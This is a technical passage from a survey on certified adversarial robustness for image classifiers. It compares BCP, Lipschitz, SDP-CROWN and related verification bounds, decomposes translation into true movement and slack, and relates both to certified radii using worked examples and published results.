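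At the penultimate layer, BCP has a ball of radius $\rho$ around the activations $h(x)$ and a box with midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$. Write $c = W_y - W_m$ for the difference between the last layer's rows for the label and the rival. Up to a constant from the biases, the smallest margin is the solution of

$$\min_{h'} \; c \cdot h' \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert h' - h(x) \rVert_2 \le \rho, \qquad |h'_i - \mu_i| \le r_i \text{ for all } i.$$

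A general-purpose solver would be too slow inside a training loop, so Lee and colleagues use a short iterative procedure. It starts at $p = h(x) - \rho\, c/\lVert c\rVert_2$, the worst point in the ball alone. If $p$ lies in the box, the procedure ends. Otherwise, it moves every coordinate that is outside its interval to the nearest limit. Let $I$ be the set of clipped coordinates and $F$ the rest. Clipping brings $p$ closer to the centre of the ball, which leaves room to move the coordinates in $F$ further out. The procedure multiplies their displacement from the centre by

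$$\eta = \frac{\sqrt{\rho^2 - \lVert p_I - h_I(x) \rVert_2^2}}{\lVert p_F - h_F(x) \rVert_2} \;\ge\; 1,$$

which returns $p$ to the surface of the ball. This may push more coordinates past their limits, so the two steps repeat until none is outside. If every coordinate has been clipped, there is nothing left to rescale and the answer is a corner of the box. The translation is then $t_m(x;y) = c \cdot (h(x) - p)$. As printed, the update multiplies the coordinates in $F$ themselves by $\eta$, which is the same thing only if the ball is centred at the origin. The proof in the supplement makes that assumption.

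This procedure finds the minimum because the minimum lies on a path that starts at $h(x)$ and moves in the direction $-c$, with each coordinate stopping when it reaches its limit. The minimum is where this path leaves the ball, or at the path's end if it never does. Rescaling the free coordinates moves the point further along the path, so a coordinate that has reached its limit stays there. Each round clips at least one new coordinate, so there are at most as many rounds as coordinates. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Lee and colleagues observed that the problem reduces to a search over a single number, which here is the distance along the path.

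Stopping early is safe if the last step was a rescaling. The current point then solves an easier problem, with the ball and only the box limits imposed so far, so its margin cannot be higher than the true minimum. The translation can therefore be too large but not too small. In training, Lee and colleagues ran ten rounds on MNIST, one on CIFAR-10, and one on Tiny ImageNet, where memory allowed no more. They ran the procedure to convergence when they tested the networks.

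### The worked example, completed

At the input (1, 1) of the two-input example, the penultimate ball has centre (2, 1) and radius $2\epsilon$, and the box has half-widths $2\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The last layer gives $c = (1, 1)$, so the worst point in the ball lowers each activation by $\sqrt2\,\epsilon \approx 1.414\,\epsilon$. This is within the limit for $h_1$ but not for $h_2$. Clipping reduces the fall in $h_2$ to $\epsilon$, and rescaling increases the fall in $h_1$ to $\sqrt{4\epsilon^2 - \epsilon^2} = \sqrt3\,\epsilon \approx 1.732\,\epsilon$, which is still below $2\epsilon$. The translation is therefore

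$$t_2(x;1) = (1 + \sqrt3)\,\epsilon \approx 2.732\,\epsilon,$$

compared with $2.828\,\epsilon$ for the ball and $3\epsilon$ for the intervals. Most of what clipping takes away, rescaling gives back, and the net reduction relative to the ball is only 3.4%.

At (1.5, 0), the second activation is already 0 and cannot fall, so clipping removes its whole displacement and rescaling moves $h_1$ to its limit. The translation is $2\epsilon$, the same as for the intervals. In the other direction, $h_2$ can rise by $\epsilon$ and $h_1$ by $\sqrt3\,\epsilon$, so the largest rise in the margin is again $2.732\,\epsilon$. Their average, $\tau$, is 16.3% lower than for the ball and lower than for the intervals. The values for $\epsilon = 0.3$ are as follows.

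| Bound | $t_2(x;1)$ at (1, 1) | $\tau$ at (1, 1) | $t_2(x;1)$ at (1.5, 0) | $\tau$ at (1.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
| Intervals, last layer merged | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| Ball and box together | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.600 | 0.710 |

The intersection of the ball and the box is still not exact at (1, 1). The true set of activations there is an ellipse with half-axes $2\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, which lies inside the intersection but does not fill it.

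### The measured reduction in τ

Lee and colleagues report that BCP lowers $\tau$ by an average of 55.4% on MNIST, 45.8% on CIFAR-10 and 25.3% on Tiny ImageNet, relative to the ball alone. The perturbations had an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58 on MNIST and 36/255, about 0.14, on the other two. Since the ball's $\tau$ is the same for every input, the average percentage reduction equals the percentage reduction in the average $\tau$. Lee and colleagues do not explain why the reduction is smallest on Tiny ImageNet.

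Violin plots show how $\tau$ varies between inputs. The width of each plot at a given height indicates how many inputs have that value, and a dotted line marks the constant $\tau$ of the ball. The variation comes entirely from the box, as in the worked example, where the same network and $\epsilon$ gave reductions of 3.4% and 16.3%. The text gives only the means, not standard deviations or quantiles. The vertical axis runs to 7 for MNIST and to 1 for Tiny ImageNet, but the heights are not comparable across datasets because the logits have different scales and MNIST has a much larger radius.

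The paper does not specify which network the dotted line, labelled "w/o BCP", belongs to. It could be the BCP-trained network with the box dropped from the calculation, or a second network trained without the box. The first reading seems more likely because the paper's logit-space pictures, which compare both bounds on BCP-trained models, use the label that way. However, the supplement also uses "without BCP" for separately trained networks.

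On the first reading, the percentages isolate the effect of the box on a fixed network, while on the second they also include differences between the networks' weights. Lee and colleagues found that training with BCP led to a Lipschitz constant 17.2% larger than training without it, so a line from the second network might well be lower, in which case the percentages would understate the box's effect.

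### The reviewer's objection

Another NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Lee and colleagues called this evaluation of tightness problematic. The reviewer argued that removing the box naturally makes the bound looser, and that the fair comparison would be with IBP under the same $\ell_2$ perturbations. The first point is correct, at least if both values come from one network. The intersection of the box and the ball lies inside the ball, so adding the box cannot increase $\tau$. The size of the reduction is still informative, because the box could have enclosed the ball and changed nothing.

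The authors responded with an IBP experiment, and the reviewer acknowledged a large improvement and asked them to publish it. The final paper includes IBP on CIFAR-10, where its certified accuracy is less than half of BCP's on both architectures tested, but doesn't include a $\tau$ for IBP. The accuracies come from networks trained separately with each method, so they show which method trains the more certifiable network, whereas the reviewer had asked which bound is tighter.

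Computing the missing number would have been easy. For a box alone, the translation is

$$t_m(x;y) = c \cdot \bigl(h(x) - \mu\bigr) + \sum_i |c_i|\, r_i,$$

and one could evaluate it on the BCP-trained networks with the boxes from plain IBP. This would put IBP at a disadvantage, since those networks had adapted to a different bound, but it would at least hold the network fixed.

IBP is also unlikely to do well under the $\ell_2$ norm, because it must first enclose the ball of inputs in a box. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the corners of this box are $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times as far from the image as the ball's surface. On MNIST, where pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a box that lets every pixel change by 1.58 contains every possible image. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, BCP must instead enclose a box of $N$ input values in a ball of radius $\sqrt N \epsilon$. Its certified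 accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this norm was about the same as IBP's.

### Deleting inactive neurons from the Lipschitz product

Because BCP's ball ignores the box, its radius reflects how strongly the network can stretch any input, including inputs very different from the one being certified. Huang and colleagues address this weakness with the local constant described earlier. They use the limits from BCP's boxes to find constant neurons, then delete those neurons' rows and columns from the weight matrices. The deletion is safe because a constant neuron passes no change on to the next layer, and removing a row or column cannot increase a matrix's largest singular value.

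An ordinary ReLU is constant only when its input stays at or below zero. Huang and colleagues add a learned upper threshold, so that strongly active neurons become constant too. In their example network, each of the first two layers multiplies the three coordinates by 3, 2 and 1, and the last layer adds them up. The global Lipschitz bound is $3 \times 3 \times \sqrt3 \approx 15.6$. At the input (1, −1, 0) with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first neuron's input stays above the threshold of 1 and the second's stays negative, so only the third neuron's output can change. Deleting the constant neurons reduces every factor to 1, so the local bound is also 1.

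Most of the reduction in the constant in this example comes from the threshold. With ordinary ReLUs, only the second coordinate would drop out, and the constant would be $3 \times 3 \times \sqrt2 \approx 12.7$. The first coordinate, which the network stretches most, would remain. How much the constant falls thus depends less on how many neurons are constant than on whether they belong to the coordinates the network stretches most.

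Huang and colleagues do not exploit neurons that are always active, because the resulting bound can exceed the global constant. These neurons act linearly, so one could multiply the weight matrices on either side before taking the largest singular value, and the norm of a product is often much smaller than the product of the norms. But in a network with two hidden layers, separating the always-active neurons from the uncertain ones splits the function into four terms, and the bound must add the norms of all four.

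They compare the local and global constants on CIFAR-10 for networks with the same architecture but different training. The reductions in the table below are calculated from their figures. Adversarial training, which trains on attacked images, is included as a case without a certified loss.

| Training | Global constant | Local constant | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $1.52 \times 10^9$ | $4.81 \times 10^8$ | 68% |
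| Adversarial | $2.27 \times 10^4$ | $1.85 \times 10^4$ | 19% |
| BCP | 11.35 | 11.08 | 2% |
| With the local constant | 7.89 | 6.68 | 15% |

For the coarser Lipschitz condition, the translation is proportional to this constant, so the last column also gives the reduction in translation. The largest reduction has no practical use because a constant of several hundred million cannot certify anything at a visible perturbation. On the BCP-trained network, deleting neurons reduces the constant very little, while the box lowered $\tau$ on CIFAR-10 by almost half. The two figures may come from different architectures, and a network trained with the box may have adapted to it, but they suggest that the box already captured most of the local information available in such networks. The reduction is larger in networks trained with the local constant, partly because that training rewards neurons whose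 output is constant.

The two methods can be combined by replacing the global ball in the intersection with a smaller one, but this requires a separate calculation for every input. Power iteration for the second-last layer of the CIFAR-10 network took 137 steps on average. Huang and colleagues avoid most of these calculations by skipping inputs that the global constant already certifies and inputs for which PGD finds an adversarial example, which leaves 13.8% of the test set.

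### Fitting linear bounds to a ball

Enclosing a ball in a box also loosens the bounds of verifiers that are much tighter than IBP. Many of them propagate linear bounds to construct a linear function $g \cdot x + h_0$ that lies below the margin everywhere in the perturbation set, and then minimise this function. They construct it using an interval for every neuron, so they require it to be valid on a whole box around the ball. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the slopes $g$ but recomputes the offset $h_0$ so that the function only needs to be valid on the ball. This weaker requirement allows a higher offset.

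For one layer of ReLUs with output weights $c$ and inputs within $\epsilon$ of a centre $\hat x$, they prove that $c \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ge g \cdot x + h_0$ holds for any $\lambda > 0$ with

$$h_0 = -\frac12 \Bigl( \lambda\bigl(\epsilon^2 - \lVert \hat x \rVert_2^2\bigr) + \frac1\lambda \sum_i \bigl(\min\{0,\, s_i,\, c_i - s_i\}\bigr)^2 \Bigr), \qquad s = g + \lambda \hat x.$$

The formula comes from semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices that can represent how neurons limit one another. The time needed to solve the semidefinite problem for a whole network grows roughly as the cube of the number of neurons. Chiu and colleagues avoid this by working out the solution for one layer by hand, which leaves a single number $\lambda$ per layer to tune.

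When the centre is zero and the slopes are those of a standard linear bound, the offset is $-\epsilon\lVert \min\{g, 0\}\rVert_2$ with the best $\lambda$ and $-\epsilon\lVert \min\{g, 0\}\rVert_1$ with the box. The 1-norm is between 1 and $\sqrt n$ times the 2-norm, where $n$ is the number of neurons. This is why the paper claims that the new bound can be up to $\sqrt n$ times tighter. One later passage has "at least" $\sqrt n$, but only "at most" follows from the theorem.

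The factor applies to the offset, and the gain in translation is smaller. Take $-\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ as the margin, with $n$ inputs in a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around zero. The slopes are all $-\tfrac12$, which contributes $\tfrac12\sqrt n\,\epsilon$ to the translation under either method. The offset adds $\tfrac12 n\epsilon$ when it has to hold on the box and $\tfrac12\sqrt n\,\epsilon$ when it has to hold on the ball. The translations are therefore

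$$\tfrac12\,(n + \sqrt n)\,\epsilon \;\text{ for the box} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt n\,\epsilon \;\text{ for the ball},$$

and the second is exact. The improvement is a factor of $(\sqrt n + 1)/2$, roughly half of $\sqrt n$ when $n$ is large. For two inputs, it is 1.21, compared with 1.41 for the offset.

There is no such formula for deeper networks or other centres, so Chiu and colleagues measured the effect. On each of three networks, they paired ten correctly classified images with their nine rival classes and averaged the lower bounds on the margin over these 90 cases, at each of several perturbation sizes. Subtracting each average from the average unperturbed margin gives the mean translation for the rivals relevant to the certificate. SDP-CROWN gave higher lower bounds, and therefore smaller translations, than both the linear bounds it modifies and the pairwise Lipschitz formula.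 The NeurIPS reviewer had wanted a similar comparison from BCP, with several bounds tested on one fixed network, but Chiu and colleagues did not test BCP.

The choice of networks affects the ranking. Chiu and colleagues retrained all of theirs to have small global Lipschitz constants, which helps the Lipschitz formula. On their largest CIFAR-10 network, the Lipschitz formula certified 47.5% of 200 images, the unmodified linear bounds 2.5%, and SDP-CROWN 63.5%. SDP-CROWN is not always the tightest. On a small MNIST network, a full semidefinite relaxation certified 53% of the images and SDP-CROWN 32.5%, but the full relaxation took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow for the other networks in the comparison.

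## Separating a loose bound from a sensitive network

A translation can be large because the outer bound is loose, or because the network is sensitive and its margin falls a long way within the perturbation set. A loose bound calls for a better verifier, while a sensitive network may need retraining. The normalised translation $\tau$, which averages the translations over all ordered pairs of classes, does not distinguish between these cases.

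### Splitting the translation

The true translation $t^*_m(x;y)$ is the largest fall in the margin that some input in the perturbation set actually causes. Its definition is that of the translation, with the exact image in place of the outer bound. The remainder is the slack:

$$t_m(x;y) = t^*_m(x;y) + s_m(x;y), \qquad s_m(x;y) = \min_{\zeta \in z(B)} (\zeta_y - \zeta_m) - \min_{\zeta \in \hat z(B)} (\zeta_y - \zeta_m).$$

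The slack is never negative, because the outer bound contains the exact image. Averaging over all ordered pairs of classes gives

$$\tau = \tau^* + \bar s,$$

where $\tau^*$ is the mean true translation and $\bar s$ the mean slack. Only $\bar s$ measures looseness. The other term depends on the network, the input and $\epsilon$, and no choice of bound can reduce it.

For a linear classifier $z = Wx + b$, $\tau$ can be positive even when the bound has no slack. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the largest possible drop in the margin between classes $j$ and $i$ is exactly $\epsilon\lVert W_j - W_i\rVert_2$, and the pairwise Lipschitz formula gives the same number. A network whose last layer has only zero weights has a $\tau$ of zero, but it is useless as a classifier because it produces the same logits for every input.

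The split also explains why a certificate fails. Let $M$ be the unperturbed margin against a rival class. If $t^* \ge M$, some input in the perturbation set reaches the decision boundary, so no sound bound can certify the input. If $t^* < M \le t$, the certificate fails only because of the slack.

In the two-input example at $(1, 1)$, both hidden units stay active, so the margin is the linear function $2x_1 + x_2 - 2$ and its true translation is $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2}\,\epsilon \approx 2.236\,\epsilon$. The unperturbed margin is 1. At $\epsilon = 0.4$ the margin falls by at most 0.894, but the ball gives a bound of 1.131 on the fall and BCP's intersection of ball and box gives 1.093, so neither method certifies the input even though it is robust. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the true translation is 1.118, which exceeds the unperturbed margin, so the input is no longer robust.

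### Comparing two bounds on one network

If bounds A and B apply to the same network, input and $\epsilon$, the true translation cancels when we subtract:

$$\tau_A - \tau_B = \bar s_A - \bar s_B.$$

The difference in $\tau$ is therefore exactly the difference in mean slack, even if nobody knows either slack. Percentages do not have this property. If B is the tighter bound, then

$$\frac{\tau_A - \tau_B}{\tau_A} = \Bigl(1 - \frac{\tau^*}{\tau_A}\Bigr)\, \frac{\bar s_A - \bar s_B}{\bar s_A}.$$

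The factor in brackets is below 1 whenever the network's output depends on its input, so the tighter bound reduces the slack by a larger percentage than it reduces $\tau$. The table gives the values for the example network, in multiples of $\epsilon$.

| Bound | $\tau$ at (1, 1) | Mean slack at (1, 1) | $\tau$ at (1.5, 0) | Mean slack at (1.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact image | 2.236 | 0 | 2.118 | 0 |
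| Ball | 2.828 | 0.592 | 2.828 | 0.710 |
| Intervals, last layer merged | 3.000 | 0.764 | 2.500 | 0.382 |
| Ball and box together | 2.732 | 0.496 | 2.366 | 0.248 |

At $(1, 1)$, adding the box to the ball cuts $\tau$ by only 3.4% but removes 16.3% of the slack. At $(1.5, 0)$, it cuts $\tau$ by 16.3%, coincidentally the same figure, and removes 65% of the slack. The certificate depends only on the fall in the margin, and for that the box removes all the slack, leaving a translation of $2\epsilon$, which is the true value.

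The percentage cuts that Lee and colleagues report are likewise lower limits on the share of slack removed, provided that both values of $\tau$ come from one network. The smallest cut was 25.3%, on Tiny ImageNet. There, $\tau^*$ is at most 74.7% of the ball's $\tau$, because it cannot exceed the smaller $\tau$. If $\tau^*$ were 60% of the ball's $\tau$, the cut would have removed 63% of the slack. The box may thus work as well on Tiny ImageNet as on MNIST, with real movement of the logits making up a larger part of $\tau$, but the published numbers are not enough to determine whether it does.

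### Geometric and functional loss

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of slack in a verifier, geometric loss and functional loss. Geometric loss arises when the verifier encloses the possible inputs to a ReLU layer in a larger, simpler set. Functional loss arises when it then replaces the ReLUs with linear bounds that are lower than they need to be on that set. All the slack in the table at $(1, 1)$ is geometric, because the ReLUs there act as linear units. A verifier that propagates linear bounds back to the input would have no slack at this point.

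α-CROWN, a widely used verifier of this kind, tunes the slopes of its linear bounds. The 2026 paper shows that it has no functional loss on the box it assigns to a layer, so for that layer the problem is the box itself. SDP-CROWN, described in the previous section, intersects the box with an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. This works well until a weight matrix tilts the ellipsoid. For example, suppose that two neurons compute $x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $x_1 - 0.1x_2$ from inputs in a disc. Their values fill a narrow tilted ellipse, ten times as long as it is wide, and SDP-CROWN's construction encloses it in a circle that is ten times too wide in the narrow direction. SDP-CROWN also has some functional loss, because it keeps slopes that suit the box and adjusts only the offset.

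The new method keeps the tilted image and optimises slopes and offsets together. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without Lipschitz regularisation, it raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods. The inputs that only the new method certifies are robust, so the earlier methods failed on them because their bounds were loose.

### Limits on the unknown true translation

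To compute the slack itself, one needs the true translation, which is as hard to find as an exact answer to the verification problem. An attack gives a lower limit. If it finds an input in the perturbation set at which the margin has fallen by $t_{\text{att}}$, then $t_{\text{att}} \le t^*$, and

$$t - t_{\text{att}} = s + (t^* - t_{\text{att}}).$$

The left-hand side is the attack's margin minus the verified margin, and papers often report it as the tightness of a bound. It overstates the slack by however much the attack falls short of the worst input. A second, tighter bound provides a limit from the other side, since the difference between two translations is a difference in slack. Combining them gives

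$$t_A - t_B \;\le\; s_A \;\le\; t_A - t_{\text{att}}.$$

For the ball at $(1, 1)$, BCP shows that the slack is at least $0.096\,\epsilon$. A poor attack that changes only $x_1$ lowers the margin by $2\epsilon$, which shows that the slack is at most $0.828\,\epsilon$. The true slack is $0.592\,\epsilon$.

Even when measured against this poor attack, the ball's gap falls by 11.6% with BCP. This is closer to the true 16.3% than the 3.4% cut in $\tau$ is, because the attack accounts for part of the true translation. In general, the percentage cut in the gap lies between the percentage cut in $\tau$ and the true percentage, as long as the attack does at least as well as leaving the input unchanged.

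An exact solver removes the uncertainty on small networks. The usual approach is a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU that could be active or inactive. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) found that the program's running time grows exponentially with the number of these variables. Researchers therefore set time limits, and an average over only the inputs the solver finishes probably favours the easy ones.

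E-Globe narrows the range for the smallest margin by tightening both its upper and lower limits. For the upper limit, it writes each uncertain ReLU's input as $p - q$, where $p$ and $q$ are non-negative and $pq = 0$. At least one must be zero, so $p$ is exactly the ReLU's output. A local solver then searches for the lowest margin subject to these equations. Any point that satisfies them corresponds to a real evaluation of the network, so its margin is a valid upper limit even if the solver stops at a poor local minimum. In practice the solver enforces $pq = 0$ only to within a tiny tolerance, which Li and colleagues say changes the limit by less than $10^{-5}$. They report much tighter upper limits than PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, over radii spanning up to three orders of magnitude.

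E-Globe computes the lower limit using branch and bound with linear relaxations. When the two limits differ by less than a chosen tolerance, the slack of the final bound must be below that tolerance. By default, however, the program stops once it has determined whether the smallest margin is positive. This is enough for a certificate, but to measure slack, users must request the full calculation.

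Gaps to an attack, like $\tau$, double if every logit is doubled. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) avoids this problem with a relative gap, which subtracts the IBP bound from the smallest margin in a sample of perturbed inputs and divides the result by the scale of the observed margins. This gap is meant to describe how difficult an instance is for verifiers that rely on relaxations. Since sampling can miss the worst input, the numerator may still overstate IBP's slack.

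### Counting undecided inputs

Some papers measure the gap as a share of test inputs instead of a difference in logits. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) compares the share of test inputs for which a property can be proved with the share for which an attack finds no violation. The proved share can fall below the true share by at most the difference between these two figures.

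Qin and colleagues also test properties other than keeping the predicted class. One requires the classifier's probabilities to stay on labels close in meaning to the correct one, so that confusing a ship with a truck matters less than confusing it with a frog. On CIFAR-10, the verification-adversarial difference for this property was below 0.9 percentage points at every $\ell_\infty$ radius up to 6/255. Another property limits the expected error of a system that adds two handwritten digits. For this property, the difference was below 1.5 points up to a radius of 2/255 but about 13 points at 6/255. Qin and colleagues suspect that products of probabilities make their relaxation loose. The looseness in these tests comes from relaxing the property as well as the network.

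Their third experiment replaces the attack with a nearly exact solution. A network predicts the next state of a damped pendulum, which should never gain energy. The state consists of only three numbers, so they could search a grid of 239,000 points. At a radius of 0.02, the search found no violation for 73.98% of test states, and the relaxation verified 70.00%. At 0.06, the difference was 22.05 percentage points. A grid can miss violations between its points, so the share of states with no violation found is also an upper limit on the share that are robust.

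The pendulum figures are hard to reconcile with another passage in the same paper, which gives a verified share of 64.16% at radius 0.06, apparently for the same model. The share of states without a violation cannot rise as the radius grows, so a difference of 22.05 points would mean a verified share of at most 51.93%.

Counting inputs detects slack only when the slack changes a verdict. A slack of 5 changes no verdicts if every true worst margin exceeds 5, while a slack of 0.1 leaves most inputs undecided if their worst margins lie between 0 and 0.1. Qin and colleagues measured these differences on the more verifiable of the two models they trained for each task, so the small differences on CIFAR-10 may not hold for other networks.

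A tighter verifier can help rule out a weak attack as the cause of a large gap between attack and verifier results. In *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, Chiu and Zhang (2023) tested 1,000 MNIST images on a network trained against attacks, at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0. PGD failed to break 774 of them, and the best possible verifier based on the triangle relaxation certified 209, leaving 565 undecided. Their own semidefinite method certified 762, so at least 553 of the 565 undecided images were robust, and the triangle relaxation missed them because it was too loose. On an ordinarily trained network at radius 0.7, their method still left 104 images undecided, for unknown reasons.

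### Gaps across a range of radii

Chiu and Zhang also measure the gap in logits. They average the verified margin over 90 pairs of an image and a rival class, as Chiu and colleagues later did for SDP-CROWN. To show how the gap grows, they plot this average and the average margin that PGD reaches against the $\ell_2$ radius for three small MNIST networks, one trained normally, one on attacked images and one with Wong and Kolter's certified loss.

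The semidefinite method in the 2023 paper works with a matrix that represents products of neuron values. If this matrix has rank 1, the problem is the exact one. Allowing a higher rank $r$ enlarges the set of solutions, so the minimum can only fall:

$$\phi_1 \ge \phi_2 \ge \dots \ge \phi_{n+1},$$

where $n$ is the number of neurons, including the inputs, and $\phi_{n+1}$ is the ordinary semidefinite bound. Chiu and Zhang solve the problem at a rank of at most 10, which needs far fewer variables. They then use the solver's multipliers, which measure how strongly each constraint affects the minimum, to compute a lower limit that holds even if the solver has stopped in the wrong place.

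All ranks share the same dual problem, so the certified value cannot exceed $\phi_{n+1}$. Using a low rank saves computation but does not change the slack of the semidefinite relaxation. A stronger version of the method reduces this slack by adding limits on each neuron's input. The solver's error reportedly shrank to about $10^{-8}$, so the measured gap consists almost entirely of the relaxation's slack and PGD's shortfall.

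Chiu and Zhang argue that a bound only needs to be tight at radii where PGD's margin is positive. Every fast relaxation must become loose at a large enough radius, because exact verification is NP-hard. But once PGD finds a negative margin, the input is not robust, and a tighter bound could not certify it. By this standard, their stronger version does well on all three networks, because its bound stays close to the PGD curve until that curve crosses zero. The linear relaxations become loose at much smaller radii. In the SDP-CROWN experiments, α-CROWN's average bound also dropped rapidly, and fastest on the largest network.

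The argument is correct for a single image and rival. More precisely, the certificate succeeds when the slack is smaller than the true worst margin. A loose bound is good enough at a small radius, but the bound must be tighter as the worst margin approaches zero. The argument is less reliable for averages. PGD's average margin can be positive even after the attack has broken several of the 90 pairs, because large margins against easy rivals offset negative ones. The average also weights all nine rivals of an image equally, although the hardest one usually determines whether the image is certified.

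Certified training is an exception to the argument. Its loss depends on the verified margins of all training inputs, including those that an attack can break, so looseness affects what the network learns even when the bound is already below zero.

### The relaxation's own worst input

A gap to PGD takes many passes through the network, which is expensive to repeat at every training step. Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, use a cheaper attack that the relaxation supplies for free. A linear relaxation yields a lower bound on the margin of the form $g \cdot x' + h$, and the input that minimises it has an explicit formula. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it is $\tilde x = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, and under the $\ell_2$ norm, it is $\tilde x = x - \epsilon\, g/\lVert g\rVert_2$. They pass this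 input through the real network and subtract the verified margin:

$$d = \bigl(z_y(\tilde x) - z_m(\tilde x)\bigr) - \min_{\zeta \in \hat z(B)} (\zeta_y - \zeta_m).$$

Since $\tilde x$ is a real input in the perturbation set, $d$ is at least as large as the slack. If $d = 0$, the bound is exact and $\tilde x$ is a true worst input. This can happen even when some ReLUs can be either active or inactive, as in the one-input toy network at $\epsilon = 0.6$. There, the relaxation's worst input is $x = -0.6$, and the verified and real margins are both 0.2.

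A large $d$ is harder to interpret. Suppose the margin is $1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - 0.1x$ for inputs between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 1, at $x = 0$. A relaxation with parallel lines replaces the two ReLUs with $x/2$ and $-x/2$, which cancel to leave $1 - 0.1x$. The minimum of this relaxed margin is 0.9, at $x = 1$, where the real margin is 1.9. So $d$ is 1.0, even though the slack is only 0.1.

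Zhu and colleagues sum $d$ over the rival classes and add it to the loss from the verified margins. They point out that reducing $d$ need not raise the verified margin, because the real and verified margins can fall together. They found that a second penalty, $r$, worked better. It compares the activations inside the network with the points where the relaxed ReLU touches the real one, and if they all match, the bound is exact.

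Their results with Wong and Kolter's training method include ten comparisons of training with and without the penalties, nine of which use both $d$ and $r$. Adding the penalties shrank the difference between certified error and error under a 100-step PGD attack in eight of the ten, left it the same in one and increased it in one. The table shows five of the comparisons that use both penalties, with errors in per cent and the change from training without the penalties to training with them.

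| Network | $\ell_\infty$ radius | Certified error | PGD error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers of 100 units | 0.1 | 14.85 → 13.32 | 10.9 → 10.9 | 4.0 → 2.4 |
| MNIST, two layers of 100 units | 0.3 | 61.39 → 56.05 | 49.4 → 44.3 | 12.0 → 11.8 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, approximate bounds | 0.3 | 42.70 → 41.36 | 26.0 → 24.0 | 16.7 → 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 2/255 | 53.19 → 51.52 | 48.0 → 47.0 | 5.2 → 4.5 |
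| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 8/255 | 74.04 → 73.74 | 68.8 → 68.5 | 5.2 → 5.2 |

In the first row, PGD succeeds as often as before, so the lower certified error probably reflects less slack in the bound. In the second row, the certified error falls by 5.3 points, but the PGD error falls by 5.1 and the error on unperturbed images by 7.1. Most of that gain came from a network that is more accurate and more resistant to attacks, even though the penalties were designed to tighten the bound.

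## From translations to certified radii

A tighter bound may not change whether the certificate succeeds at one $\epsilon$, but may still allow it to succeed at a larger $\epsilon$. The certified radius measures this gain. It is a distance in input space, so it can be compared directly with the boundary distance, unlike a translation, which is a difference between logits at a fixed $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ grows, the certified radius is reached when the translation equals the margin.

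### The radius as a crossing point

For a fixed input and label, let $M_m$ be the unperturbed margin against rival $m$ and $t_m(\epsilon)$ the translation at perturbation size $\epsilon$. Since the certificate succeeds when every translation is smaller than its margin, the certified radius $R$ and the boundary distance $R^*$ are

$$R = \sup\{\epsilon : t_m(\epsilon) < M_m \text{ for every } m\}, \qquad R^* = \sup\{\epsilon : t^*_m(\epsilon) < M_m \text{ for every } m\},$$

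where $t^*_m$ is the true translation. Slack in the bound is the only reason why $R$ can fall short of $R^*$.

With a global Lipschitz bound, the translation is $K_m\epsilon$, where $K_m$ is the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer times $\lVert W_y - W_m\rVert_2$. It reaches the margin at $\epsilon = M_m/K_m$, so

$$R = \min_{m \ne y} \frac{M_m}{K_m}.$$

The rival with the smallest ratio determines the radius, and it may not be the runner-up, the rival with the smallest unperturbed margin. The coarser condition uses the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the whole network, so all rivals share one constant and the runner-up always determines the radius. Brau and colleagues give the shared constant as $2^{1/q}L$ for any $\ell_p$ norm on inputs and logits, with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The factor $2^{1/q}$ is $\sqrt2$ for the $\ell_2$ norm and 2 for the $\ell_\infty$ norm. In the $\ell_\infty$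 case, the label's logit can fall by the full $L\epsilon$ while the rival's rises by the same amount.

At the input (1, 1) of the two-input example, the margin is 1 and every translation is proportional to $\epsilon$ up to the certified radius. That radius is $1/3 \approx 0.333$ for the intervals, $1/2.828 \approx 0.354$ for the ball and $1/2.732 \approx 0.366$ for BCP, which intersects the ball with a box. The boundary distance is $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.447$, so BCP certifies 82% of it.

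Suppose a tighter bound cuts the deciding translation by a fraction $p$. If the translation is proportional to $\epsilon$, its slope falls from $K$ to $(1-p)K$, and the radius grows by a factor of $1/(1-p)$, unless another rival becomes the deciding one first. At (1, 1), BCP cuts the translation by 3.4% relative to the ball, which extends the radius by 3.5%. At (1.5, 0), it cuts the translation by 29.3%, which extends the radius by 41%, from 0.354 to 0.5, the full distance from that point to the boundary.

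### Translations that are not proportional to ε

A global Lipschitz constant applies everywhere, so the ball's translation is exactly proportional to $\epsilon$. BCP's box depends on which ReLUs can switch within the perturbation set, and that changes with $\epsilon$. An active unit's contribution to the fall in the margin stops growing once its lower limit reaches zero, which makes the translation grow more slowly than $\epsilon$. An inactive unit contributes nothing until $\epsilon$ is large enough to activate it, which makes the translation grow faster than $\epsilon$.

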